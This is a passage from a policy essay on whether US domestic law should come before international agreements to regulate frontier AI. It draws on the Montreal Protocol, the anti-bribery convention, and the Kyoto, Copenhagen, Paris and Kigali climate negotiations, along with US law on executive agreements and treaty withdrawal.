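Critics reply that the power to regulate domestically does not include the power to make international commitments. They hold that the separation of powers requires every agreement to rest on the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress. The objection has some merit, because a legislature may be willing to let an agency limit mercury this year but want to remain free to change its mind, which an international agreement makes harder. Wirth (2021) raises a different objection in *Executive Agreements Relying on Implied Statutory Authority*. He accepts that the United States had made agreements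 in this way before, especially on air pollution, but thinks Bodansky and Spiro make sweeping claims about the Obama administration's approach that need checking against earlier practice.

The courts may never decide who is right, because people who challenge executive agreements usually can't show the personal harm required to sue. In practice, that leaves the decision to presidents, subject to any resistance from Congress.

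### What a federal AI law would make possible

If Congress passed a law letting a federal agency license frontier models and stop dangerous training runs, a president could agree with China, without a Senate vote, that both countries would apply limits the agency already had the power to impose. The president could defend the agreement on the same grounds as the Minamata Convention.

Congress could also give the president clearer authority by law to conclude agreements on frontier AI with countries that meet certain conditions, as the CLOUD Act does for data sharing. These would be ordinary congressional-executive agreements, so the critics' main objection would no longer apply.

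Either version avoids the need for 67 votes in the Senate, but most bills still need 60 votes there to end debate, as well as passage by the House and the president's signature. The bigger advantage is that Congress would vote once and the president could then make several agreements under the same law. The law would still have to match the agreements, or they would face the same problem as Basel.

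Without such a law, a president could still:

- make a sole executive agreement about matters within the president's own powers, such as some aspects of how the armed forces use AI, as long as it stayed clear of the arms control statute;
- make an agreement that existing statutes already allow the government to carry out, perhaps including emergency powers, whose reach over AI companies is uncertain;
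- make a political commitment;
- sign a more ambitious agreement and ask Congress to approve and implement it in a single law, as it did for the US–Mexico–Canada deal.

The last option is close to the parallel order, since Congress would pass the law after negotiators had something to show it but before the United States was bound. Neither US law nor State Department practice requires legislation before talks begin.

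A president couldn't easily hide these agreements from Congress. Since September 2023, the Secretary of State has had to send congressional leaders a monthly list of new agreements, with the text of each and its legal authority. The Secretary must also report non-binding deals likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, but not those made under defence or intelligence powers, so a non-binding deal on military AI could go unreported.

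### How a later president could undo it

Political commitments and sole executive agreements are the easiest to leave, because the president can both make and end them alone. An agreement that rests on general regulatory statutes would probably be just as easy to leave, since Congress never voted on joining it and so had no occasion to set terms for leaving.

Congress can write exit rules into the law authorizing a congressional-executive agreement, as it did when it required a year's notice before the United States could leave the World Health Organization. If the law has no such rules, the Justice Department holds that the president may withdraw without Congress's approval. The department said this about NAFTA in 2018, but a new agreement replaced NAFTA before anyone could test that view in court.

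A treaty with 67 Senate votes behind it may not be much safer, because the Constitution doesn't mention withdrawal. When members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding whether a president can withdraw alone. According to Just Security, the mainstream legal view is that a president may withdraw if international law permits it and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress prohibits it. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced its exit from more than 60 international agreements and organisations. According to Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026), they included the UN's 1992 climate convention, an Article II treaty.

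A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of the Senate or an act of Congress. It appears to be the first statutory ban of its kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). Congress could pass a similar ban for an AI treaty, but the Justice Department claimed in 2020 that only the president has the power to leave treaties and that Congress can't restrict it. That year the first Trump administration left the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed countries to fly over one another's territory, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required.

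Scholars disagree about which form is more durable. Nyarko found that Article II treaties outlasted executive agreements. He attributes the difference to the political effort of getting Senate consent, which makes a treaty a stronger signal of commitment. It is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the form itself, since presidents may save the Senate route for agreements they already expect to last. Hathaway, by contrast, argues in *Treaties' End* (2008) that congressional-executive agreements can be the more reliable commitments.

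If a president leaves an Article II treaty, it is unclear whether a successor can rejoin using the Senate's original consent or needs another 67 votes. An agreement like Minamata would be simpler to rejoin, because the successor could accept it again as long as the domestic law was still in force.

A licensing statute would survive a president's withdrawal from an AI agreement. A president can end the agreement with a formal notice, but only Congress can repeal the statute, although an administration could enforce it weakly. Congress could also repeal the statute while the agreement remained in force. American companies would then no longer have to follow the rule, but the United States would still be obligated to other governments to maintain it.

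## Did earlier US law lead to the ozone and anti-bribery treaties?

In the late 1970s, the United States twice imposed rules on its own companies that most foreign competitors did not face, and it later signed treaties that spread similar rules abroad. The Montreal Protocol followed the 1978 restrictions on CFC spray cans, and a 1997 international convention followed a 1977 law against bribing foreign officials. Both cases seem to resemble the hypothetical country A, whose companies wanted a treaty once they had to obey a strict law at home. But the earlier laws may not have caused the treaties, and the 1978 restrictions covered only one use of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol limits.

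### From spray cans to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Congress held hearings that year but passed neither of the two bills before it, according to *Stratospheric Ozone*, Nangle's (1989) legal history of US controls. Consumers and local governments moved faster. Oregon banned CFC spray cans in 1975, and companies such as SC Johnson advertised CFC-free products. Almost every American company had abandoned CFC sprays before the federal government banned them (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

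In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the head of the EPA to propose regulations for any substance that, in his judgment, might reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer and endanger public health. He did not have to prove that harm had occurred. Congress also called on the president to seek international agreements on the subject.

The federal ban on CFC propellants followed in March 1978, with exceptions for essential uses. Some people had urged the Food and Drug Administration to wait because most other countries had not started to regulate. The agency recorded this objection in its final rule but went ahead. A copy of the rule is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)*.

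In October 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering a freeze on CFC emissions from the remaining uses, such as refrigeration, foam and solvents. Environmental lawyers call this an endangerment finding, a formal judgment that CFCs threatened public health. Nangle describes it as only an advance notice of a possible rule. The EPA never issued the rule, and in 1983, under President Reagan, it told Congress that it had no immediate plans to regulate CFCs further.

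Meanwhile, CFC production recovered. According to Nangle, world output of the two main CFCs had peaked in 1974 at more than 700 million kilograms and had almost returned to that level by 1986. *We Saved the Ozone Layer. We Can Save the Climate* (2012), by a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, says production returned to its peak in the mid-1980s. The ban had not solved the problem, because Americans were using more CFCs for other purposes and most of the world still allowed them in sprays.

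NRDC sued the EPA in 1984, arguing that the 1980 notice had triggered the agency's duty to regulate. The two sides settled, and the resulting court order required the EPA to publish a proposed decision on further CFC rules by 1 May 1987 and a final one by 1 November.

Meanwhile, governments agreed on the Vienna Convention in March 1985, but it only committed them to general cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. American industry accepted the idea of international limits in September 1986, and formal negotiations on a protocol opened that December. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

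The Senate approved the protocol unanimously in March 1988. The rules that cut American production and imports by half came only in August, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). So when the United States ratified the protocol that spring, it had no rule in force to limit CFCs in refrigerators, foam or solvents, but an eleven-year-old statute let the EPA write one. Mercury was a similar case, since existing legal authority later let the United States join the Minamata Convention without a new law.

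After that, the treaty's parties and the United States alternated in tightening their rules. In June 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in November Congress wrote a similar phase-out into the Clean Air Act, with stricter interim targets. In 1992 the parties moved the date up to 1996, and the EPA proposed a rule to match. The parties could act quickly because a two-thirds vote can tighten the schedule for chemicals the treaty already controls, and the change binds even countries that voted against it, as DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*.

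### Each side proposed its own rule

By the early 1980s, the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned most CFC sprays. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU, had instead cut the use of CFCs in sprays by 30% from 1976 levels and agreed not to add production capacity.

Each side then tried to get other countries to adopt its approach. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential CFC sprays (*Ozone Diplomacy*, 2019). The EC wanted a cap on production capacity. The ban would have cost American companies almost nothing, since they had already switched, while European companies would have had to change their products. The cap would have let European factories keep raising output until they reached full capacity. Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention contained no limits on CFCs.

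This was a real example of the problem described earlier, in which two countries legislate first and their laws then obstruct a deal. American officials helped end the deadlock by giving up their own model. Before the 1986 talks, they settled on an overall emissions limit that would let the market decide which products to replace (Militello, 2019, *The Battle of Montreal*). The old rule still had some appeal in Washington, where a 1987 options paper in the US Department of State's records listed, as one option, insisting on a general aerosol ban before discussing any freeze or reduction.

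In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985), the European Commission planned to re-examine its CFC policy in parallel with the protocol talks. The review would take place in the second half of 1986, in time for the last stages of the talks, so that Community decisions would be consistent with the protocol. The final treaty limited each country's total production and consumption and let each country choose how to comply.

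The United States got no credit for acting early. The Montreal Protocol measured cuts from 1986 levels, so the CFCs that Americans had already removed from spray cans didn't count towards the target. Reagan had instructed the delegation that it need not ask for credit.

### Why American industry changed sides

The 1978 ban let American diplomats show that spray cans did not need CFCs. But it gave American companies little reason to want a treaty, because a company that saves money by complying with a rule has little to fear from foreign rivals who are free to ignore it. Andersen and colleagues report that the alternatives for sprays were so cheap that Mexico's aerosol industry led its own switch.

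DeSombre gives the ban more credit, because it started the first search for substitutes and signaled to companies that more rules might follow. But she reports that DuPont, the major American manufacturer, stopped its research into other substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed it only in 1986. In 1980, companies that made or used CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against regulation. If the ban had made companies want a treaty, the Alliance should have been asking for one by then.

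The threat of further American rules fits the timing better. In March 1986 the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, indicated that the agency would not wait for proof that the ozone layer was thinning before deciding whether to regulate. By May the agency was under a court order. In September the Alliance dropped its blanket opposition to controls.

The threat of domestic controls could give a company reason to support a treaty. Suppose, using invented figures, that controls applied only in the United States would cost a company $100 million, partly in sales lost to foreign rivals, and that the same controls under a treaty would cost it $60 million. If *p* is the chance of American-only controls when there is no treaty, the company expects to lose $100*p* million without a treaty and $60 million with one, so it should support the treaty when *p* is above 0.6. That chance was surely low in 1983, when the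 EPA had no plans to regulate, and much higher by late 1986.

Declassified papers show that American officials reasoned in a similar way. One set accompanies the briefing by the chief US negotiator, Benedick (1987), in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. In its request for authority to negotiate, approved in November 1986, the State Department said an important goal was to protect American industry from being disadvantaged by rules that the Clean Air Act might require. It also warned that regulating alone before an agreement "could undercut the global control effort". So the officials who wanted a strong treaty sought to use the prospect of further regulation to get it, rather than regulate further first.

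By June 1987, bills in both houses of Congress would have cut American CFC use by up to 95% whatever other countries did, and the Senate had voted 80–2 for a resolution calling for a treaty with cuts of at least 50%. Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to the attorney general that further American-only controls would be the worst possible outcome for industry and consumers. Shultz had a reason to stress this danger, since he was trying to win over a cabinet that included several opponents of regulation. But his department had made the same argument seven months earlier, before the cabinet dispute came to a head.

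David Doniger of NRDC, who brought the lawsuit, also says in NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* that the settlement gave treaty supporters leverage. He has an interest in saying so, but the government's papers support him.

Industry's position also changed gradually. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed a limit on the future growth of production capacity, which was closer to the European position than to the EPA's. By June 1987 it officially supported at least a global freeze on production.

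Scientific evidence may also explain the shift. Benedick, a former negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that American companies had recognised a growing scientific consensus. Militello similarly thinks that a large international assessment in 1986 influenced the Alliance. The influence of the science is hard to separate from that of the regulatory threat, because stronger evidence of harm also made it more likely that the EPA would have to act.

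### The ozone hole, substitutes and the White House numbers

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol did not rely on the ozone hole, though it is probably the best-known explanation for the treaty. Benedick recalls that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly during the talks, because existing models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. The first results from a major Antarctic expedition came about two weeks after the signing, and a scientific panel established the link to CFCs beyond dispute only in March 1988. Militello agrees that the discovery had a negligible effect on the negotiations.

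That may go too far. Benedick's testimony argued for acting before the science is certain, so he had reason to play down the hole, and NRDC says it added urgency. Alarm in Congress and among the public could have mattered even while the cause was in doubt. The hole better explains why governments tightened the treaty so quickly afterwards. In March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused to stop making CFCs, then reversed himself three weeks later, after the panel had reported, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*.

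Companies also had no replacements ready for most uses. In 1986 the Alliance concluded that fully satisfactory alternatives would not become available in the foreseeable future. DeSombre argues that companies believed this and were not hiding better products, since they had stopped the research. Several announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses in 1988, after a treaty had guaranteed them customers. Shultz thought companies could make the first 20% cut with existing products but would need new ones for the next 30%, which they would have 8 to 12 years to develop. Substitutes therefore made a modest first step easier, but the prospect of controls did more to produce substitutes than substitutes did to produce controls.

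The White House's economists entered the dispute late, in May 1987. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs, and that a further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that published the Council's analysis, argues that this work helped persuade the administration. In June, Reagan overruled a group of officials, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, who wanted a weaker treaty.

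The analysis can't explain why the United States entered the talks or why industry changed sides, because both happened months earlier. It may well explain why Reagan held out for a total cut of 50% when several agencies would have accepted 20%. If so, the threat of American-only rules led industry to accept a treaty, and the economists helped make that treaty strong.

None of this explains why Europe agreed. The EC had become the world's leading producer of CFCs after the American ban and exported many products that contained them. Benedick once came across an official EC negotiating instruction on the letterhead of a French chemical company. American diplomats lobbied hard, and West Germany and Japan told them the lobbying had made both countries rethink their positions. According to the timeline in *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, Congress also threatened trade bans alongside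 American-only cuts. The protocol itself restricts trade in CFCs with countries that stay out, so a producer that refused to join stood to lose export markets. The evidence on European motives is thinner than on American ones, but without trade pressure the EC would have had good reason to let the United States regulate alone and take American producers' customers.

### Twenty years to a bribery convention

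The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. Congress passed it after more than 400 companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments. No other major exporting country had a comparable law, and some, including Germany, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. American companies complained that they were losing contracts to foreign rivals that could still pay bribes.

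The United States tried to negotiate an anti-bribery agreement through the United Nations in the late 1970s and failed. Companies meanwhile lobbied to weaken the US law, and Congress gave them part of what they wanted in the trade act of 1988, which narrowed the offence and added defences. In the same act, Congress called on the president to negotiate an agreement in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The talks sped up in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration made them a priority and corruption scandals in Europe made foreign bribery harder to defend. Governments signed the convention on 17 December 1997. The United States amended its law to comply in November 1998 and ratified the convention the following month.

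The American bribery law is better evidence than the aerosol ban that an existing law can create demand for a treaty. It was costly to American companies from the start, and they wanted either relief from it or the same rule for everyone else. But the law was in force for twenty years before the convention, so it can't have been enough by itself. In most of the other countries that joined, the convention came first, and they had no law against bribing foreign officials until it required one.

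### Baptists and bootleggers

DeSombre's general account of how domestic rules spread abroad involves an alliance of "Baptists and bootleggers". The phrase comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws closed their legal competitors. In her version, campaigners and companies may first fight over a domestic rule. Once the companies have lost, they want foreign rivals to bear the same costs or lose access to the American market, and the campaigners want the rule to protect more of the environment. DeSombre (1995), in *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment*, found this pattern in the history of 13 US laws that restrict imports to make other countries adopt conservation measures.

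In her later book she covered endangered species, air pollution and ocean fisheries. According to Stevis, in *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*, a review of the book, she found no case in which one group could push a rule abroad without engaging the other's interests. Whether other countries then accepted the rule depended mainly on two conditions:

- The United States made a credible threat of sanctions, which the alliance of companies and campaigners helped to sustain.
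- It had enough market power over the other country to outweigh the cost of adopting the rule.

Ozone was the most successful case she studied. The United States accounted for about 30% of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the US Department of State, and the Montreal Protocol could not take effect until countries accounting for two-thirds of consumption had ratified it. The unsuccessful cases included attempts to make other countries regulate tuna fishing in their own waters.

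DeSombre's cases start with rules that already existed in the United States or in an international agreement, so they can show which rules spread but not that a treaty needs a domestic rule first. Stevis adds that DeSombre treats the government mostly as responding to outside pressure, although government agencies sometimes take the lead. The ozone case supports his point, because Shultz and the EPA fought other parts of the administration for a strong treaty, while American industry stayed out of the dispute in the final months.

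### How far frontier AI fits

Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, just as a few large chemical companies dominated CFC production, which makes a rule easier to write and enforce. If Congress imposed a costly rule on American developers, they would have the same reason as the Alliance to want it applied to their Chinese rivals. Groups that campaign on AI safety could act as the Baptists, supporting the rule on moral grounds. State AI laws might even have the same effect as Oregon's ban on CFC aerosols.

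But the law would have to be costly for developers. Companies could comply cheaply with a duty to publish safety reports, as they could with the aerosol ban, and would gain little from extending it to others. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments were more effective because they obliged an agency to act once it expected harm, and because an outside group could sue if the agency didn't. An AI statute with both features could put pressure on developers before the government had regulated any models. Developers could still lobby for repeal, as companies did with the bribery law, and argue that American-only rules would let China take the lead.

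A bigger difference is that an AI developer who has to cancel a training run has no substitute to sell. The companies that made CFCs also invented many of the replacements, so the ozone treaty gave them a new market when it destroyed the old one. The comparison works better for an AI treaty that requires safeguards or testing, because companies could still sell the models that met the requirements.

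CFCs were also not a source of military rivalry between countries. Armed forces used them widely, but Andersen and colleagues report that military organisations rewrote their specifications and helped develop alternatives. Governments that expect frontier AI to bring a military advantage have their own reasons to refuse limits, whatever their companies want, and DeSombre's account barely covers those reasons.

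Her conditions for success are also harder to meet. The United States could shut Chinese AI products out of its market, but that would be a weak threat to companies with a large home market. American controls on advanced chips might give it more leverage. But the pressure would have to outweigh what China expects to gain from frontier AI, and US pressure fell short of that test over tuna, where less was at stake.

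## What happened when the US negotiated on climate without a domestic law?

During the ozone talks, the EPA could threaten to regulate American companies under an existing statute. American climate negotiators had no comparable threat in the 1990s. In 1992 the United States ratified the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which set no binding limits on emissions, and Congress passed no law to limit greenhouse gases. Over the next 25 years, American presidents negotiated on emissions three times without such a law, at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris.

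### Kyoto: the Senate objected in advance

On 25 July 1997, about four months before the Kyoto conference, senators voted 95–0 on what a climate treaty would have to contain, with five not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The text, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), is better known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution, after the Democrat Robert Byrd, from the coal state of West Virginia, and the Republican Chuck Hagel. It had no legal force. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that:

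- set new limits for developed countries without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period; or
- would seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution also called for a detailed explanation of any laws or regulations that a treaty would require. So the senators expected legislation to accompany a treaty but did not insist that it come first. Their main demand was about what other countries would do.

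In Putnam's terms, the Senate had announced the limits of its win-set, and the negotiators then agreed to a text outside it. The Kyoto Protocol committed the United States to average emissions 7% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012, and set no limits for China or India. Iida's work links failed ratification to uncertainty about domestic politics, but there was very little uncertainty in this case. Byrd (1998) told the Senate in a speech, *Global Climate Change*, that six senators, including Hagel, had joined the American delegation.

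The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, saying it would wait for meaningful participation by developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, on much the same two grounds as the resolution, and the United States never had to make the 7% cut. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress* had wrongly warned that other countries would treat the signature as binding and that the United States would have to honour it.

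### Canada ratified and then left

Canada's government could ratify Kyoto without a two-thirds vote, and did so in December 2002. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, which compares Canada with five other jurisdictions, considers electoral incentives, leaders' principles and political institutions as explanations for such decisions. Canada's institutions made it easy to promise more than the country was ready to deliver. Its target was to cut emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but its governments relied largely on subsidies and voluntary programmes. By 2009 emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended.

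This looks like involuntary defection by the Liberal governments that ratified the treaty but didn't adopt adequate policies. The Conservative government that withdrew had never wanted to meet the target, so its defection was closer to voluntary. Strictly speaking, the withdrawal wasn't a breach, because the protocol allowed members to leave.

Canada eventually passed an implementing law in 2007, when opposition parties outvoted the minority government and required it to produce a plan for meeting the Kyoto target. In its plan, the government said Canada would miss the target, and in 2008 a federal court declined to intervene. Such a law may do little for a treaty if the ministers who must carry it out oppose it, whether it passes before or after ratification.

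The Senate's high threshold kept the United States out of a commitment it probably wouldn't have met, while Canada's easier procedure let it make a commitment that it then failed to meet. Other governments are disappointed when a country stays out, but they can at least plan for its absence.

### Copenhagen: a pledge that depended on Congress

In 2005 the Senate passed a resolution calling for mandatory limits on emissions, though it kept the condition that they should not significantly harm the economy, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Kyoto Anniversary* points out. After the 2008 election, Democrats controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and President Obama tried to pursue a domestic law and an international agreement at the same time.

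On 26 June 2009 the House passed the Waxman–Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. It would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits, with a target of 17% below the 2005 level by 2020. The United States took the same figure to the Copenhagen climate conference that December. In its formal pledge, it said the cut would be in line with expected legislation and the final number would depend on what Congress enacted.

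Congress did not enact the climate bill. Forty-four House Democrats had voted against it, and Senate leaders gave up on their version in July 2010 because they couldn't find 60 votes. Opponents could also still cite the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Lieberman, in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, noted that the resolution covered negotiations at Kyoto "or thereafter".

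The Copenhagen pledge was a political commitment, so the United States breached no legal obligation when the bill failed. Other governments could also see from the pledge's wording that Congress might not pass the legislation. This is an advantage of the parallel order, but it meant that nobody could rely on the pledge.

The country met the target anyway. Net emissions were about 13% below the 2005 level in 2019 and about 21% below it in 2020, when the pandemic cut travel and output, according to the EPA's emissions inventories. Cheap natural gas had also displaced a lot of coal. A government can therefore keep a promise without a law if markets move the right way. Markets are unlikely to help it keep a promise to limit frontier training runs, since competition pushes developers towards larger ones.

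### Paris: an agreement written to avoid the Senate

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 legally obliges countries to submit emissions targets and report on their progress, but not to meet the targets. In the conference's last hours, American lawyers noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. That word would have created a legal obligation and probably required Senate consent. The organisers changed it to "should" as a technical correction, and Obama brought the US into the agreement in September 2016 through an executive agreement.

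Because the US had no domestic climate law, its negotiators could not promise a binding target. They pressed for an agreement without one, which shaped the treaty for every country. Other countries also had their own reasons to avoid binding targets, so it is hard to say how much stronger the text would have been if Congress had passed the Waxman–Markey bill.

The Obama administration's target was to cut emissions 26–28% from the 2005 level by 2025. To meet it, the administration relied heavily on the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 EPA rule for power plants under the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court suspended the rule in February 2016 by five votes to four, but Obama still joined the Paris Agreement seven months later. The rule never took effect, and in 2022 the Court held that Congress had not given the EPA the power to regulate in that way. The legal authority behind the Paris target was therefore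 much less secure than the existing authority that had been enough for the mercury treaty.

The United States first left the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020 and rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to the 21st Century Chronicle. President Biden then set a new target of cutting emissions by 50–52%. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program.

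Between the two withdrawals, Congress passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean energy but put no general cap on emissions. President Trump withdrew the US from the Paris Agreement again while the law was in force, and in July 2025 Congress cut back many of the subsidies. This suggests that a domestic law does little to protect a treaty when the president opposes both, though a law that limited emissions might have been harder to work around.

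### How much the United States has undone since 2025

In February 2026, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. The final rule, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), is based on what the agency calls the best reading of the Clean Air Act. In September, EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most Biden-era greenhouse gas rules for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. It isn't yet clear whether courts will accept repeals this broad, according to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*.

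If the courts accept the agency's reading, a later president could not simply reissue the rules, and so would lack the domestic authority that Obama used to support his Paris target.

The United States is also leaving the UNFCCC. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), a formal notice to the treaty's members, gives 27 February 2027 as the withdrawal date. Leaving makes a return to the Paris Agreement harder because only UNFCCC members can join it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* reports that no other country has announced that it wants to leave the UNFCCC.

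Some Democrats in Congress are already preparing for the US to return to climate negotiations. *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that a delegation to November's UN climate conference hoped to rebuild the country's credibility. One member, Yassamin Ansari, predicted that a return to climate leadership would need a Democratic administration in 2029.

### Kigali: negotiate, legislate, ratify

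One climate agreement went much better. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the refrigerants that replaced CFCs, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. On 15 October 2016, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down. Developed countries have to cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

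The Obama administration tried to restrict HFCs through regulation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Kigali Amendment Offers Little Benefit to the Climate* criticises this effort as part of a habit of avoiding the Senate. A federal appeals court struck down a central part of the rule in 2017. A group of Republicans asked President Trump to send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate, but he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022).

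Congress legislated anyway, passing the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act as part of a large spending bill that became law on 27 December 2020. An almost identical earlier bill had 16 Republican cosponsors, according to the Congressional Record (2022). The act required the EPA to cut HFC production and imports 85% by 2036, the same cut negotiators had agreed on in Kigali. President Biden sent the Kigali Amendment to the Senate in 2021, and senators approved it 69 to 27 on 21 September 2022, five votes more than they needed with 96 present. The United States was already meeting its obligations under the amendment when it ratified, as NRDC's *U.S. Joins Crucial Kigali Agreement Phasing Down HFCs* noted.

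So the law came before ratification but four years after the negotiation. Under a strict domestic-first rule, American diplomats would not have negotiated in 2016, and Congress would have had no international schedule to match.

Before that vote, senators unanimously added a declaration that China should no longer count as a developing country under the protocol. Senators still held the objection behind Byrd–Hagel 25 years later, but this time they made it a condition, and it didn't block the treaty.

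The HFC law has also lasted better than the climate rules. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the EPA's use of the AIM Act (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*), and in October the United States was still a party to the Kigali Amendment (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues 2026, *10 Years After Kigali*). But this year the EPA gave industries five more years to phase out some uses, and manufacturers, environmental groups and California all sued (Chemnick 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*). Industry is divided, and one refrigeration company is suing because it thinks the agency's rollback didn't go far enough (McKenna 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

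### Did the missing law cause the failures?

Political conditions such as strong opposition or public alarm can affect the chances of both a domestic law and a treaty. Kigali succeeded after Congress had legislated and Kyoto failed when it hadn't, but this doesn't show that the legislation made the difference.

Suppose 100 proposed treaties face strong domestic opposition, another 100 face weak opposition, and a prior law has no effect on ratification. Where opposition is strong, 10% of treaties have a prior law and 10% are ratified. Where it is weak, both figures are 80%.

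| Domestic opposition | With a prior law | Ratified | Without a prior law | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Weak | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 90 | 65 (72%) | 110 | 25 (23%) |

In this invented example, treaties with a prior law succeed about three times as often as those without one, even though the law has no effect. To measure the actual effect of a prior law, a researcher would have to compare treaties that faced similar opposition, and a handful of climate negotiations doesn't include enough of them.

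The available evidence mostly suggests that opposition was a deeper cause than the lack of a domestic law. The Byrd–Hagel vote came before there was any protocol to implement. In 2010 Senate leaders couldn't find 60 votes for a climate bill, so they were very unlikely to find 67 for a treaty with the same target. In Australia, which had also refused to ratify Kyoto, a change of government was enough to bring ratification in December 2007, almost four years before the country passed a national carbon-pricing law.

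Scholars disagree about where the opposition came from. The legal scholar Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, looks at the costs and benefits to each country. By the official estimates he used, the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits and cost it $21 billion, and cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. For Kyoto, he used estimates of about $12 billion in benefits and $325 billion in costs. By these estimates, the United States had good reason to adopt both a law and a treaty on ozone, but neither on climate.

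Estimates of climate damage depend heavily on what they count, and Kyoto's figures look particularly low if the treaty is seen as a first step towards wider cuts. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change and how much more governments would have to do about it. This is a fair criticism of Sunstein's comparison, but it also helps explain why opposition to Kyoto was so much broader.

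A national total also doesn't show who within the country bears the costs. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2020) argues that conflict between winners and losers within countries explains climate policy better than the fear that other countries will free-ride, or benefit from others' emissions cuts without making their own. It finds that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do or whether a treaty deals with free-riding. On this view, a coal-state senator who complains about China may really be concerned about the cost to the coal industry.

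The Paris Agreement offers some support for this, because many of the same American interests opposed it even though it asked every country, including China, for a target. But China had promised only that its emissions would peak around 2030, so opponents could still call the deal lopsided. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, also object that theories of free-riding don't predict the behaviour that Aklin and Mildenberger looked for. A country that benefits from its own cuts will make some of them without a treaty, but fewer than would be best for the world.

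The HFC case fits both explanations. Phasing down HFCs was cheap for the country, and American manufacturers expected to sell the replacements. The AIM Act probably still helped, because once it was law, ratification imposed few new costs and senators had less to fear from it. The act also gave the EPA powers that the 2017 court decision had shown it lacked. But the companies and Republicans who made ratification possible had supported the phase-down before the act passed, so the law may have turned existing support into a commitment without creating much of that support.

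### What went ahead without an American law

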